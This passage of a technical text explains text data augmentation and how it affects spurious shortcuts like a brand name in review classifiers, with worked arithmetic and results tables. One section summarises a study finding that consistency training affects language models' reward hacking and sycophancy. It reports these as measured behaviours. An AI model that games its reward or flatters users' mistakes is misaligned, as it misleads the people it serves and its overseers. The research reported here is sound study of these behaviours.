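The best-known collection of methods is EDA, short for "easy data augmentation". Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, took loose inspiration from computer vision and defined four operations:

- **Synonym replacement** picks *n* words at random, ignoring stop words, and replaces each with a synonym from a dictionary.
- **Random insertion** picks a word, finds a synonym for it and inserts the synonym at a random position, *n* times over.
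- **Random swap** exchanges the positions of two words, *n* times over.
- **Random deletion** removes each word with probability *p*.

The program makes each copy by applying one randomly chosen operation, and the copy keeps the original's label. A setting α fixes the share of words to change, so *n* is α times the length of the text, and *p* equals α. With α at 10%, a twenty-word review gets two replacements.

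*Back-translation* translates a text into another language and back. In *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020) translated each English sentence into German, translated the German back into six English versions, and chose the ones furthest from the original wording.

The method in *SSMBA* (2020) corrupts a text, for example by masking some of its words, and has a model reconstruct it. The idea is that natural texts make up a small region of all possible strings of words. Corruption moves a text out of that region, and reconstruction moves it back to a nearby point, which should be a slightly different natural text.

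*Mixup* blends two examples inside the model. If their internal representations are *h*₁ and *h*₂ and their labels are *y*₁ and *y*₂, the new example is λ*h*₁ + (1 − λ)*h*₂ with the label λ*y*₁ + (1 − λ)*y*₂, where λ lies between 0 and 1. Finally, a developer can ask a language model to paraphrase an example.

The table applies each method to the negative review "My Orvella kettle boils quickly but the lid leaks".

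| Method | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | "My Orvella kettle boils rapidly but the lid leaks" |
| Random insertion | "My Orvella cover kettle boils quickly but the lid leaks" |
| Random swap | "My lid kettle boils quickly but the Orvella leaks" |
| Random deletion | "My Orvella kettle boils quickly but the lid" |
| Back-translation | "My Orvella kettle boils fast, but the lid is leaky" |
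| Masking and refilling | "My Orvella kettle boils quickly but the spout leaks" |
| Mixup with a positive review, λ = 0.7 | No readable text; the label is 70% negative and 30% positive |
| Paraphrase by a language model | "The water in my Orvella heats up fast, though it drips from the lid" |

The brand name is still there in every readable version, while random deletion has removed the complaint.

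### Why the shortcut survives

Suppose the shop makes one copy of each of its 1,000 reviews and deletes each word in the copies with probability 0.1. On average, "Orvella" remains in 180 × 0.9 = 162 of the 500 positive copies and 20 × 0.9 = 18 of the 500 negative ones. The ratio is still 9, so the token weight is still 2.20. Any edit that removes the name at the same rate from positive and negative reviews leaves the weight unchanged, because it shrinks both counts by the same factor.

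Deletion creates some copies with no brand name, about 50 positive and 50 negative, and the classifier has to use the other words to classify them. But deletion removes opinion words just as often. If a review contains the brand name once and a single opinion word, 9% of its copies lose the name but keep the opinion word, and another 9% do the reverse. Deletion therefore trains the classifier to rely on the brand name as much as it trains it to use other words.

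The other three EDA operations rarely change the name. Swapping only moves it, insertion adds words around it, and synonym replacement leaves it alone because no dictionary lists a synonym for "Orvella". Translation programs and language models normally copy brand names unchanged, and a paraphrase that keeps the name leaves the counts at 180 and 20, however much the other words change.

Refilling is a partial exception, because the model may insert a different brand. Suppose the program masks the name in 20% of the copies and the model picks either brand with equal probability, whatever the opinion. One name in ten changes, so "Orvella" appears in 162 + 32 = 194 positive copies and 18 + 48 = 66 negative ones. Adding the original reviews brings the totals to 374 and 86, and the weight falls from 2.20 to 1.47. However, a language model will not insert "Orvella" if the name was absent from its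 training data. The name then remains only where the program left it unmasked, and it is still nine times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. With a famous brand, the model may be more likely to insert a well-regarded name in a positive review, which restores the correlation.

Mixup preserves the link in a different way. With positive labeled 1 and negative 0, the average label is 0.9 for Orvella reviews and 0.4 for the rival's. An equal blend of one review of each has an expected label of 0.65. The blend contains half the name and half the extra positivity associated with it, so a linear classifier would find the same relationship as before.

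Careless edits can even make the shortcut more useful to a classifier. In Eisenstein's miniature language, favourable adjectives occur in 95% of positive sentences and 5% of negative ones, which gives them a token weight of 2.94, compared with 2.20 for Orvella. If 10% of the augmented copies reverse the opinion but keep the old label, favourable adjectives occur in 86% of the copies labelled positive and 14% of those labelled negative, and their weight drops to 1.82. Orvella's weight doesn't change, so in the copies the brand predicts the label better than the opinion does.

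General-purpose augmentation may still be useful. A builder might use it to enlarge a small dataset, to improve a pretrained model that has plenty of data, or to maintain accuracy when the data change. The evidence for these three uses is very different.

### Stretching a small dataset

Wei and Zou tested EDA on five tasks, including sentiment and question-type classification, with recurrent and convolutional networks, which were standard before large pretrained models. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five tasks and both networks.

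| Training examples | Without EDA | With EDA |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76.9% | 79.9% |
| 2,000 | 84.6% | 85.4% |
| 5,000 | 86.9% | 87.8% |
| All | 87.8% | 88.6% |

Training with EDA on half of the data matched ordinary training on all of it. Wei and Zou recommend sixteen copies of each text with 5% of the words changed for 500 examples, and four copies with 10% changed for 5,000 or more. Deleting a few words produced some of the largest gains of any operation, but deleting up to half of them severely hurt performance.

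Their evidence that the altered sentences kept their correct labels is less convincing. They trained a recurrent network on one of the tasks without augmentation, gave it nine altered versions of each test sentence, and plotted its internal representations. The altered versions landed close to their originals, which they took as a sign that most labels were still correct. But a network that gives too little weight to "not" would also place a sentence close to a version with the "not" removed. People would have to read the altered versions to settle the question.

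*AEDA* (Karimi, Rossi and Prati, 2021) deletes nothing and inserts only punctuation marks, at random positions. Models trained this way outperformed those trained with EDA on all five datasets tested. Because every word stays in its original order, this method is less likely to lose an opinion, but it also leaves every brand name in place. It could weaken shortcuts made of punctuation, such as the exclamation marks in He's film reviews, if the program also inserts exclamation marks into negative reviews.

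Small datasets do not always benefit from text augmentation. *Random Text Perturbations Work, but not Always* (Wang, 2022) applied EDA's four operations, and a mixture of them, to question matching, where a classifier decides whether two questions have the same intent. The table gives the average accuracy on English questions of three networks that were not pretrained.

| Training pairs | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
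|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 65.4% | 63.4% |
| 50,000 | 70.9% | 69.4% |
| 100,000 | 72.5% | 72.3% |
| 150,000 | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| 260,000 | 77.2% | 77.9% |

Augmentation did harm when data were scarce and helped only when they were plentiful, the reverse of the EDA pattern. In Chinese, it began to help earlier, at around 50,000 pairs. Wang attributes the difference to the task. A few keywords often determine a sentence's sentiment, so a garbled copy that keeps them still has the right label. Whether two questions match depends on their exact meaning, so a small edit can turn a true match into a false one. With enough genuine pairs, the networks may learn to treat the bad copies as noise. Longer training could also explain part of the gains, because every network made three passes through its data and the augmented sets were roughly ten times as large.

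If Wang's explanation is right, random edits probably help the rating classifier more than the routing classifier. A garbled review that still contains "superb" is probably positive, but swapping two words in "I replaced my Orvella with the other brand, and now the new one leaks" can change which brand the complaint is about.

Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024), in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, compared language models with established augmentation methods on six datasets, using three classifiers and two ways of training them. They varied the number of *seeds*, the original texts that a method starts from, and the number of new texts it produced. They concluded that language models, which cost more, were worth deploying only when there were very few seeds. In many cases, the established methods led to similar or better classifier accuracy, even though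 a language model's paraphrases ought to be more accurate than random edits.

Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the trade-off may have changed. But better paraphrases would not weaken the shortcut. If a dataset has ten Orvella reviews, nine might be positive by chance, and a hundred faithful paraphrases of each would produce 900 positive and 100 negative reviews, the same 9-to-1 ratio.

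### Pretrained models

Wei and Zou doubted that EDA would help pretrained models much, and Longpre and colleagues tested this. They trained three pretrained models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, on six datasets, with training sets of 500 to several thousand examples. For each combination, they tried thirty settings without augmentation, thirty with EDA and thirty with back-translation. They then trained the best version of each from twenty random starting points and averaged the test results of the ten runs that did best on separate validation data.

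The table shows how many points of accuracy the better of the two augmentation methods added, averaged over the datasets. The exceptions are the first two rows, which show Wei and Zou's results for EDA alone, on a partly different set of tasks. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

| Model | 500 examples | 2,000 examples | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | +3.8 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Convolutional network | +2.1 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
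| BERT | +1.13 | +0.82 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | +0.56 | +0.22 | -0.01 |
| RoBERTa | -0.14 | +0.02 | +0.03 |

Even these small gains are probably overstated, because they compare the better of two augmentation methods with a single baseline, and the two methods together had twice as many tuning runs. For RoBERTa, training without augmentation was significantly better in 28% of the comparisons.

Longpre and colleagues investigated why pretraining makes augmentation redundant by examining film reviews that an LSTM classified correctly only with augmentation but RoBERTa classified correctly without it. A hundred of these reviews contained 206 rare words found nowhere else in the data, compared with 116 in an average random sample of the same size. Pretraining on a large part of the web had probably already exposed RoBERTa to such words, including "wishy-washy".

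BERT on MultiNLI was the one clear exception, with relative gains of more than 2%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that inference may be hard to learn from few examples, or that augmentation may have spread annotation artifacts, such as "not" in contradictions, more evenly across the labels. They did not test the second explanation, and the deletion arithmetic counts against it, since deleting words at the same rate from every hypothesis would leave the token weight of negations at about 2.00. The artifacts would spread only if the program edited examples with one label differently from those with another, or added negations to sentences that had none.

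Random edits do not help a pretrained model either, even with plenty of data. In a later round of the question-matching experiments, Wang trained ERNIE-Gram, a pretrained Chinese language model, on between 5,000 and about 239,000 pairs. Augmentation lowered its accuracy at every size, from 78.7% to 77.5% on the smallest set and from 87.4% to 85.7% on the largest. Without augmentation, ERNIE-Gram did better with 5,000 pairs than any of the networks without pretraining did with the full dataset. When labelled text was scarce, switching to a pretrained model therefore helped far more than adding altered copies.

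All of these experiments tested on data from the same source as the training data. Shortcuts help on such data, so even a large gain would not have shown that the augmentation removed a shortcut.

### How often edits change the predicted class

Offensive language is a hard test for augmentation because a single word often decides the label. Leite, Scarton and Silva (2023) adapted Noisy Student, one of the methods in the WILDS comparison, to text in *Noisy Self-Training with Data Augmentations for Offensive and Hate Speech Detection Tasks*. They trained a first classifier, the *teacher*, on human-labelled posts and used it to label 365,456 tweets. They then trained a second classifier, the *student*, on the human-labelled posts and a balanced selection of the tweets on which the teacher was confident. In the augmented version, the student also received an altered copy of each selected tweet,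 with the label unchanged.

Leite and colleagues ran the teacher on the original and altered tweets to measure how often an alteration changed its prediction. They averaged the results over two datasets and five pretrained models.

| Method | Texts whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|
| Back-translation | 23.8% |
| Synonym replacement (30% of the words) | 23.5% |
| Swapping neighbouring words (30% of the words) | 23.3% |

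Slightly more than half of the changes were from offensive to inoffensive. Back-translation turned "Bitches and sports" into "Females and Sport", which removed the insult. A swap turned the exclamation "Man that is terrible" into "That man is terrible", a judgement on a person. Synonym replacement turned "Send me the link" into "Send pine tree state the link", presumably because ME is the postal abbreviation for Maine, whose nickname is the Pine Tree State.

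These figures measure how often the classifier's prediction changed, not how often the label became wrong, since nobody asked people to judge the tweets before and after. Leite and colleagues assume that many of the changed predictions were classifier mistakes on tweets whose meaning had stayed the same. The near-identical rates support that reading, because back-translation and word swapping damage a text in very different ways. An edit rate of 30% is also three times what Wei and Zou recommend for large datasets. The share of labels that became wrong is probably well below 23%, but it is unlikely to be negligible for this task.

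Self-training on the extra tweets raised the macro F1 score for every model, but adding altered copies usually reduced the gain. BERT's score on one dataset rose from 77.2 to 78.7 with the unaltered tweets, but only to 78.1 with back-translated copies added. Augmentation beat plain self-training in three of the ten combinations of model and dataset. Most of these differences were only a few tenths of a point, so the evidence of harm is weak, but the experiment gives no reason to expect a benefit.

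The results also suggest that more variety is not always better. Back-translation increased the vocabulary of the tweets by 39.5%, compared with 9.0% for synonyms and 4.7% for swaps, but it was never the best method. An earlier experiment by Marivate and Sefara, which Leite and colleagues summarize, supports this. On a hate-speech dataset, back-translation lowered accuracy by 2.3% and synonym replacement lowered it by 0.8%, while mixup did not lower it. On news articles and general tweets, the best methods raised accuracy by about half a percent.

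Augmentation can soften a complaint in a rating classifier's training data, just as it can remove an insult from offensive-language data. A translation program that turns "this kettle is rubbish" into "this kettle is not ideal" has changed the causal token and kept the brand name, which is the opposite of what the builder needs. Leite and colleagues propose using either a program that replaces offensive words only with other offensive words, or a language model instructed to preserve a specific part of the meaning. Either would protect the label, but the builder would still have to deal with the spurious token.

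### Accuracy when the data change

Masking and refilling has the strongest evidence of helping under distribution shift. *SSMBA* reports that the method consistently outperforms ordinary training and other augmentation methods across nine datasets and four types of model, on data from both the original source and new ones. It needs no knowledge of the task, so it is easy to try.

What such a gain means for a shortcut depends on the kind of shift. If a shop expands from kettles to toasters, its reviews will contain new vocabulary, and a classifier trained on slightly varied wording may handle them better. The recall in the Orvella example reverses what one word predicts without changing the vocabulary. Only copies that pair the name with opinions opposite to those it predicts would prepare a classifier for that, and refilling produces a few of them by accident.

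The evidence for back-translation under distribution shift is less encouraging. Longpre and colleagues report that some of them had earlier found no benefit from it when testing question-answering models on unfamiliar domains. Most of those domains resembled Wikipedia and other common sources in BERT's pretraining data. The researchers expect augmentation to help only when pretraining covered the new domain poorly, and they recommend targeted methods over generic ones.

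### Rewarding consistent answers

*Consistency training* uses altered texts by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the model's predictions differ between two versions of the same input. A simple penalty is the squared difference between the two predicted probabilities. The penalty needs no labels, so a builder can apply it to large amounts of unlabelled text. Xie and colleagues did this successfully with back-translation in 2019, although Longpre and colleagues doubt that the choice of augmentation was critical.

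The effect of the penalty depends on what differs between the two versions. The additive classifier from the Orvella example gave a mildly negative Orvella review a 77% chance of being positive. A paraphrase that keeps the brand name and the strength of the opinion also gets 77%, so the penalty is zero even though both predictions are wrong. If random deletion removes the name, the probability falls to 27% and the penalty is 0.25. But deletion removes the name in only one copy in ten, and it removes "useless" just as often, so the penalty also discourages reliance on genuine opinion words. If the two versions differed only in the brand name, the penalty would discourage reliance only on the name.

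Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what consistency training does to a model that has already learned a bad habit. One of the four habits was a shortcut that linked mentions of ambiance to positive sentiment. To create it, they took restaurant reviews with sentiment scores from 0 to 4 and kept only positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative reviews that did not. Language models trained on 2,019 of these reviews then predicted the sentiment of 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern, and on average followed the shortcut on about 40% of them.

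The models then went through one of seven kinds of consistency training. In five of them, the model wrote answers for further reviews, a procedure selected or revised those answers, and the model trained on the result. The other two used pairs of prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model to have similar internal activations on both prompts, and bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains it to give similar outputs. The table covers models of 7 to 20 billion parameters.

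| Method | Runs in which reliance on the shortcut fell | Average change in reliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the most confident of three answers | 28% | +2.2 |
| Keep the best-ranked of three answers generated in different ways | 61% | -3.9 |
| Keep answers that agree across formats | 36% | +2.5 |
| Have the model revise its draft | 48% | +0.1 |
| Have the model score its answer | 60% | -2.7 |
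| ACT | 30% | +9.5 |
| BCT | 70% | -13.2 |

No method had a statistically significant effect on reliance. Including some runs on larger models, reliance fell in 86 of 173 runs, about half. The same kinds of training had clear effects on other habits. They usually reduced *reward hacking*, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and usually increased *sycophancy*, where it agrees with a user's mistakes. Africa and Mani argue that pressure for consistency tends to remove brittle habits and strengthen stable ones.

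The Orvella review shows how a model's own answers can preserve a shortcut. The model has a 77% chance of giving the wrong label, "positive". If a procedure draws three answers and keeps the most probable one, it will keep "positive" unless all three are "negative", which happens about 1% of the time (0.23³). The wrong label therefore goes into the new training data about 99% of the time instead of 77%. The first row of the table fits this explanation, but with so few runs the result could also be chance.

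BCT is the closest of the seven to a remedy that varies the spurious feature, and it reduced reliance the most on average. But reliance rose or stayed level in 6 of its 20 runs, and BCT also seems to have damaged the models. After BCT, they averaged 25.7% across all four habits on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%, compared with roughly 52% for the five methods based on the models' own answers. Some of the reduction may come from this damage, because a model that can no longer rate reviews will also follow a shortcut less often.

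The five methods based on self-written answers looked most promising on the largest models. In ten runs with two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, they reduced reliance on the ambiance shortcut nine times, by an average of 25.5 points. Africa and Mani treat this result as exploratory because they could run each combination of model and method only once. On the same two models, the methods made reward hacking worse in all ten runs, so anyone using them to remove a shortcut would have to test for new faults afterwards.

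## Changing the spurious token while keeping the label

A builder who knows that the brand name is spurious can change it directly instead of relying on random edits. A *label-preserving edit* changes a text without changing its correct label. Here, it changes the brand name and as little else as possible. The *editor* can be a person, a fixed rule or a language model. The builder can train the classifier on the edited texts, or keep the existing classifier and edit each new review before classifying it.

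### Swapping the brand in every review

The two-way swap described earlier adds a copy of each of the shop's 1,000 reviews with the brand names exchanged. "Orvella" then occurs in 500 of the 1,000 positive texts and 500 of the 1,000 negative ones, so its token weight is 0. The classifier now gives the mildly negative review, whose other words give log-odds of -1.0, a 27% chance of being positive, whichever brand it names.

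Some swaps will make the label wrong, as happened in six of the 100 edits that a person checked for UNMASK. If 6% of the shop's copies have the wrong label, 60 of the 2,000 texts, or 3%, are mislabelled. If these errors are spread evenly across brands and labels, they only slightly reduce the weights of the opinion words. The token weight of a favourable adjective drops from 2.94 to 2.48, while that of the brand name stays at 0.

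Uneven errors do more harm. Suppose a language model associates Orvella with praise. When it rewrites the rival's 480 negative reviews as Orvella reviews, it softens 60 of them so much that they read as praise, but they keep the label "negative". If every positive review also reads as praise, 560 Orvella texts now read as praise and 60 of those are labelled "negative", while none of the rival's 500 texts that read as praise have that label. The classifier can therefore learn to treat the name Orvella as evidence of a negative review. The brand counts are still 500 and 500, so only someone who reads the copies will notice the problem.

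### Adding harmless text about the same groups

A classifier trained to detect sexism may flag "You are a good woman" because of the word "woman". *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) describes similar mistakes by toxicity classifiers with "gay" and "muslim", and lists several possible causes: who uses the site, the prejudices of the people who label the comments, and how researchers choose which comments to label.

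In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, in which some identity terms were linked to toxicity. They added harmless text containing those terms rather than editing the comments. They took this text from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be non-toxic. They labelled 1,000 samples to check, and 99.5% were non-toxic, so they could balance the data without paying for more labels. They report that this reduced the unintended bias without compromising the model's overall quality.

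Balancing by addition requires a supply of suitable text. An encyclopedia contains plenty of harmless sentences about religious groups, but no complaints about a particular kettle. To bring Orvella's weight to zero this way, the shop would need 250 more negative Orvella reviews, so that the name occurred in 270 of 750 negative reviews, or 36%, the same share as in the positive ones.

The added Wikipedia articles also differ in style from comments, so a classifier that processes words in context could learn that "muslim" is harmless in encyclopedic prose and still treat it as suspicious in a comment. Swapping terms within real comments avoids this problem because the edited copies keep the style of the originals.

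### Gendered words and grammar

For gender, the usual method is to copy each sentence and swap words such as "he" and "she" in the copy, which researchers call counterfactual data augmentation. In English, a simple list of word pairs is enough for most swaps. Lu and colleagues found in 2018 that this method significantly reduced gender stereotyping in co-reference resolution, the task of deciding which person a pronoun refers to, without harming performance.

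The same rule produces ungrammatical sentences in Spanish or Hebrew. In "el abogado está cansado" (the lawyer is tired), changing only the noun gives "el abogada está cansado". The article and the adjective have to change too, which gives "la abogada está cansada". Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, built an editor that keeps these agreements. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes its four steps:

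1. Analyse the sentence, recording its grammatical structure, the dictionary form of each word, and tags for features such as gender.
2. Change the gender of one noun that refers to a person.
3. Infer which other tags must change to agree with it.
4. Turn the dictionary forms back into words that fit the new tags.

Across four languages, the method reduced gender stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5 without sacrificing grammar. Grammar matters for removing the shortcut as well as for readability, because a classifier could recognize the edited copies by their mismatched endings, just as it could by "a Orvella".

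### Hiding company names

Another option is to remove the name. This is common in finance, where researchers use language models to rate the sentiment of old news and then test whether the ratings would have predicted share prices. A model trained on later text may contain information about how a company fared, which gives its ratings *look-ahead bias*. Researchers can't rebalance the model's training text, so they mask the company's identity in the news.

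To find the different forms of a company's name, Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, compared pieces of each headline with the official name, using a distance based on inserted and deleted characters. They replaced matches with "Blahblahblah". They then repeated the search with shorter pieces, so that "Costco" would match "Costco Wholesale Corporation", and looked for abbreviations of names with two or more words.

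The shop could mask its brands in the same way, but it would have to use one placeholder for both. If it replaced only "Orvella", the placeholder would occur in 180 positive and 20 negative reviews and have the same weight of 2.20. The shop would also have to mask the brands in every new review before classifying it. Any form that the search misses stays informative. If the misspelling "Orvela" occurs in nine positive reviews and one negative one, it also has a weight of 2.20.

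Some finance researchers also have a language model paraphrase the text around the name. According to *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), the premise is that a model without these clues must rely on the document alone. But the same document may mean different things for different firms. An announcement can signal deepening trouble if it comes from a retailer facing bankruptcy, and a model that doesn't know which firm made it lacks that context.

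A researcher can check for look-ahead bias before giving up that information. The paper derives a test that compares news from before and after the model's training cutoff. If the model benefits from look-ahead, its ratings should be more strongly related to returns before the cutoff than after it. The test assumes the relationship would otherwise have been equally strong in both periods, but markets may not be that stable.

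### When the attribute is a style of writing

A caregiver's style affects a whole medical note, so no search for names will remove it. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to particular caregivers, and a classifier can learn to diagnose the condition partly from how the note is written. That shortcut fails at a hospital with different staff. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Causal-structure Driven Augmentations for Text OOD Generalization*, developed a method called CATO that estimates what each note would have looked like if another caregiver had written it. It rests on three main assumptions:

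- The condition affects the note only through its medical content. The caregiver adds the style, and the content is fully recoverable from the note.
- Only the link between caregivers and conditions changes from one hospital to another. The frequency of each condition stays the same, and so does the way a given caregiver writes up given content.
- Recorded information about the patient, such as medications and laboratory results, accounts for any link between who wrote the note and what each caregiver would have written.

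Suppose every caregiver were equally likely to treat every condition. Under the first two assumptions, the best classifier for such data also has the best worst-case accuracy, however the link changes. Feder and colleagues approximate such data by training on a version of each note for every caregiver. Each version keeps the original note's label. With *N* notes and *K* caregivers, training minimizes the average loss over all *NK* versions. The Orvella swap is the same calculation with two brands instead of *K* caregivers.

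The third assumption helps prevent the editor from inventing content. If one caregiver mostly treats patients with high blood pressure and always records the readings, an editor that has seen only that caregiver's notes may treat the readings as part of the style and insert false ones into notes about other patients. An editor that also receives the patient's measurements is less likely to do this.

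In one of CATO's two versions, a language model receives a text and examples that have the desired attribute, such as notes by another caregiver, and rewrites the text in the style of the examples. The examples share the text's label and have similar recorded information.

The version for hospital notes uses *difference-in-differences*, a method that economists use to estimate the effects of policies. It works on the numbers that represent a note inside a language model. Let *x* be the representation of a patient's discharge summary and *x*ₚᵣₑ that of an earlier progress note. To estimate how another caregiver would have summarized patient A's stay, the method finds a similar patient B who had the same first caregiver but whose summary came from that other caregiver. It then calculates

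*x*ₚᵣₑ(A) + [*x*(B) − *x*ₚᵣₑ(B)].

Suppose one of these numbers is 2 in A's progress note, 3 in B's progress note and 7 in B's summary. B's number rose by 4, so the estimate for A's summary is 2 + 4 = 6. This assumes that the change of caregiver would have affected both patients' notes in the same way. If B's number rose partly because B became sicker, the estimate for A wrongly includes that part of the rise. Nobody could spot the error by reading the result, because the method produces numbers and not a note.

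### Reweighting instead of editing

A builder can also remove the correlation without creating any text, by making some examples count more than others during training. *Reweighting* gives each example the weight P(label) × P(brand) / P(label and brand). The weights for the Orvella data are:

| Group | Reviews | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orvella, positive | 180 | 0.56 | 100 |
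| Orvella, negative | 20 | 5.00 | 100 |
| Rival, positive | 320 | 1.25 | 400 |
| Rival, negative | 480 | 0.83 | 400 |

Each brand's positive and negative reviews now have equal total weight, and every word still comes from a real customer. But the 20 complaints about Orvella now count as much as 100 reviews, so if one of them is mislabelled, the error counts five times. By a standard formula for effective sample size, the 200 weighted Orvella reviews are worth about 72 equally weighted ones. With only two complaints about Orvella, each would have a weight of 50, and with none, reweighting couldn't balance the data. Swapping brand names creates another 480 negative Orvella reviews from the rival's reviews.

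Feder and colleagues derive upper limits on the error of each approach. For reweighting, the limit grows with the strength of the correlation and shrinks with more data. For augmentation, the limit doesn't depend on the strength of the correlation, but it includes a term for the difference between the edited notes and real ones. More data doesn't shrink that term. The comparison suggests that augmentation has the advantage when the correlation is strong and data are scarce, though upper limits can't prove which method is better.

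Feder and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where they corrupted the edits, so that the spurious features moved only part of the way to their new values. With 600 examples and a strong correlation, edits that went about 20% of the way still outperformed reweighting, but reweighting overtook them as the training set grew. Edits that went 30% of the way had the best accuracy in that comparison, 84.9% with 1,999 examples, while a classifier that saw only the relevant features reached 93.4%.

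The corrupted edits in the simulation resemble those of an editor that leaves traces of the old style. They didn't alter the features that determined the label, so the simulation doesn't justify using an editor that changes diagnoses.

### Results on clinical notes and restaurant reviews

For the clinical tests, Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on MIMIC-III, a database of over two million notes from a Boston hospital, and tested them on notes from elsewhere. On one task, identifying medical conditions, CATO raised precision, the share of flagged items that were correct, by more than seven points over ordinary training. It raised recall, the share of correct items that the classifier found, by more than eight. Reweighting, invariant risk minimization and other training methods also helped, but less.

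In another task, classifiers had to find private details left in a note after names and addresses were removed. The table gives the F1 score for this task, which combines precision and recall, and the accuracy of a restaurant-review classifier. *Out-of-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data.

| Training | Private details, MIMIC-III | Private details, other notes | Reviews, original data | Reviews, after the shift |
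|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 | 66.9 | 85% | 64% |
| Reweighting | 79.9 | 70.0 | 84% | 68% |
| Rewriting without matching | 80.4 | 66.5 | 80% | 62% |
| Rewriting with matched ratings | not reported | not reported | 84% | 70% |
| CATO | 79.7 | 71.9 | 84% | 75% |

Rewriting without matching gave the best score on MIMIC-III and the worst on other notes, so anyone who tested only on notes from the original hospital would have chosen the wrong method. CATO beat reweighting by less than two points on this task. Its whole gain over ordinary training came from precision, which rose from 53.3% to 59.8%, while recall stayed at about 90%.

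The restaurant result is larger but harder to interpret. Feder and colleagues selected reviews so that mentioning food correlated at 0.72 with the rating. They treated the mention as a sign of how much detail a reviewer gives. GPT-4 then rewrote each review in the style of reviews that had the same food and overall ratings but differed in whether they mentioned food. This produced 2,537 new reviews, compared with 1,000 for rewriting without matching and 926 for rewriting with matched ratings, so some of the advantage may come from having more new reviews.

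Mentioning food is also probably not just a matter of style. "The soup was cold" both mentions food and explains a low rating, so an editor that removes the sentence may remove the only evidence for the label.

### Injecting features and augmenting with them

If a builder can afford to augment for only a few features, it would be useful to know where augmentation helps most. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Estimating the Sensitivity of Neural NLP Models to Spurious Features*, tested eight artificial changes to film reviews:

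- doubled punctuation marks
- typing errors
- shuffled words
- random capital letters
- abbreviations, such as "b" for "be"
- missing or extra spaces
- letters replaced with similar-looking ones
- letters replaced with digits, as in "qui3t"

Zhang and colleagues first measured how easily a model learned each feature. They labeled every review at random, so that its original words could not predict the label, and then injected the feature into some or all of the reviews with one of the two labels. *Sensitivity* was the model's accuracy on test reviews with that label when the feature was present, minus its accuracy on the same reviews without it. They averaged sensitivity over injection rates from 0.1% to 100%. At 100%, every model learned every feature, so differences in the average came mostly from the lower rates.

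They then trained the models normally on the real labels and tested them on altered reviews. Finally, they added altered copies of the training reviews and measured how much accuracy on the altered test reviews improved. Across the 32 combinations of four models and eight features, models that were more sensitive to a feature lost more accuracy when it appeared in the test reviews (a rank correlation of -0.64 between sensitivity and robustness) and gained more from augmentation (0.76).

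Zhang and colleagues conclude that augmentation may do little for features to which a model is insensitive. They argue that the pattern is not simply due to sensitive models having more room to improve, but the experiment doesn't rule this out, because a model that loses little accuracy can't regain much.

The experiment also tests a different problem from the Orvella shortcut. In the augmentation stage, altered copies appeared under both labels, and nothing had linked the feature to either label. The models lost accuracy because "qui3t" is hard to recognize as "quiet", not because they had learned to associate digits with praise. The method excludes two-way swaps, since a review with an exchanged name or gender looks like any other review. So the results are better evidence about handling damaged text than about unlearning an association between a brand and a label. The four models, an older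 recurrent network plus BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, are also far smaller than current language models.

### Averaging over edited versions at prediction time

Training on edited copies requires labelled data and access to the model, and a shop that rents a classifier from another company may have neither. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, make the edits when the classifier is already in use:

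1. An editor writes one version of the incoming text for each value of the spurious attribute, such as each brand.
2. The classifier gives a prediction for each version.
3. A weighted average of the predictions becomes the answer.

If the edits are perfect, a review produces the same set of versions whichever brand it originally named. The original brand then can't affect the answer, as long as the weights don't depend on it either.

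For the review with log-odds of -1.0, the original classifier gives the Orvella version a 0.77 probability of being positive and the rival's version 0.20. The plain average of the two is 0.48, but the correct probability, based only on the other words, is 0.27.

The plain average is too high because it gives equal weight to two versions that are not equally typical. Matton and colleagues prove that the optimal weight for each version is the probability that a text with this content would have that version's value of the attribute in the training data. A review with a 0.27 chance of being positive would name Orvella with probability 0.27 × 0.36 + 0.73 × 0.04 = 0.126, and the rival with probability 0.874. The weighted average is 0.126 × 0.77 + 0.874 × 0.20 = 0.27, which matches the review's chance of being positive.

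This calculation uses the 0.27 it is meant to produce, so it shows that the right weights exist but not how to obtain them. Someone who has the training counts can skip the averaging. Matton and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the log-odds of each edited version equal the correct log-odds plus a constant for the attribute, and that constant is the token weight. Subtracting 2.20 from the Orvella version's 1.20 gives the correct log-odds, -1.0.

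Without the counts, a language model's own probabilities can provide an estimate. The method weights each edited text by the likelihood the model assigns to the text itself. This works only if the likelihoods reflect the same data as the classifications and the editor makes every version equally natural. A rare name such as "Orvella" might get a low likelihood merely because it seldom appeared in the model's training data.

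The plain average doesn't need these estimates, and it still ranks reviews correctly, because a review with more positive wording always gets a higher average. But 0.50 is a poor threshold for calling a review positive. For the Orvella classifier, the average reaches 0.50 when the other words give log-odds of -0.90, or a true probability of only 29%. The shop would need some labelled reviews to choose a better threshold.

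Matton and colleagues therefore use three checks to choose between the two kinds of weights. The likelihood-based weights must pass all three, or the method falls back on the plain average:

- Changing the attribute must shift the log-odds by at least 0.5 on average, since the weights hardly matter for a weaker shortcut.
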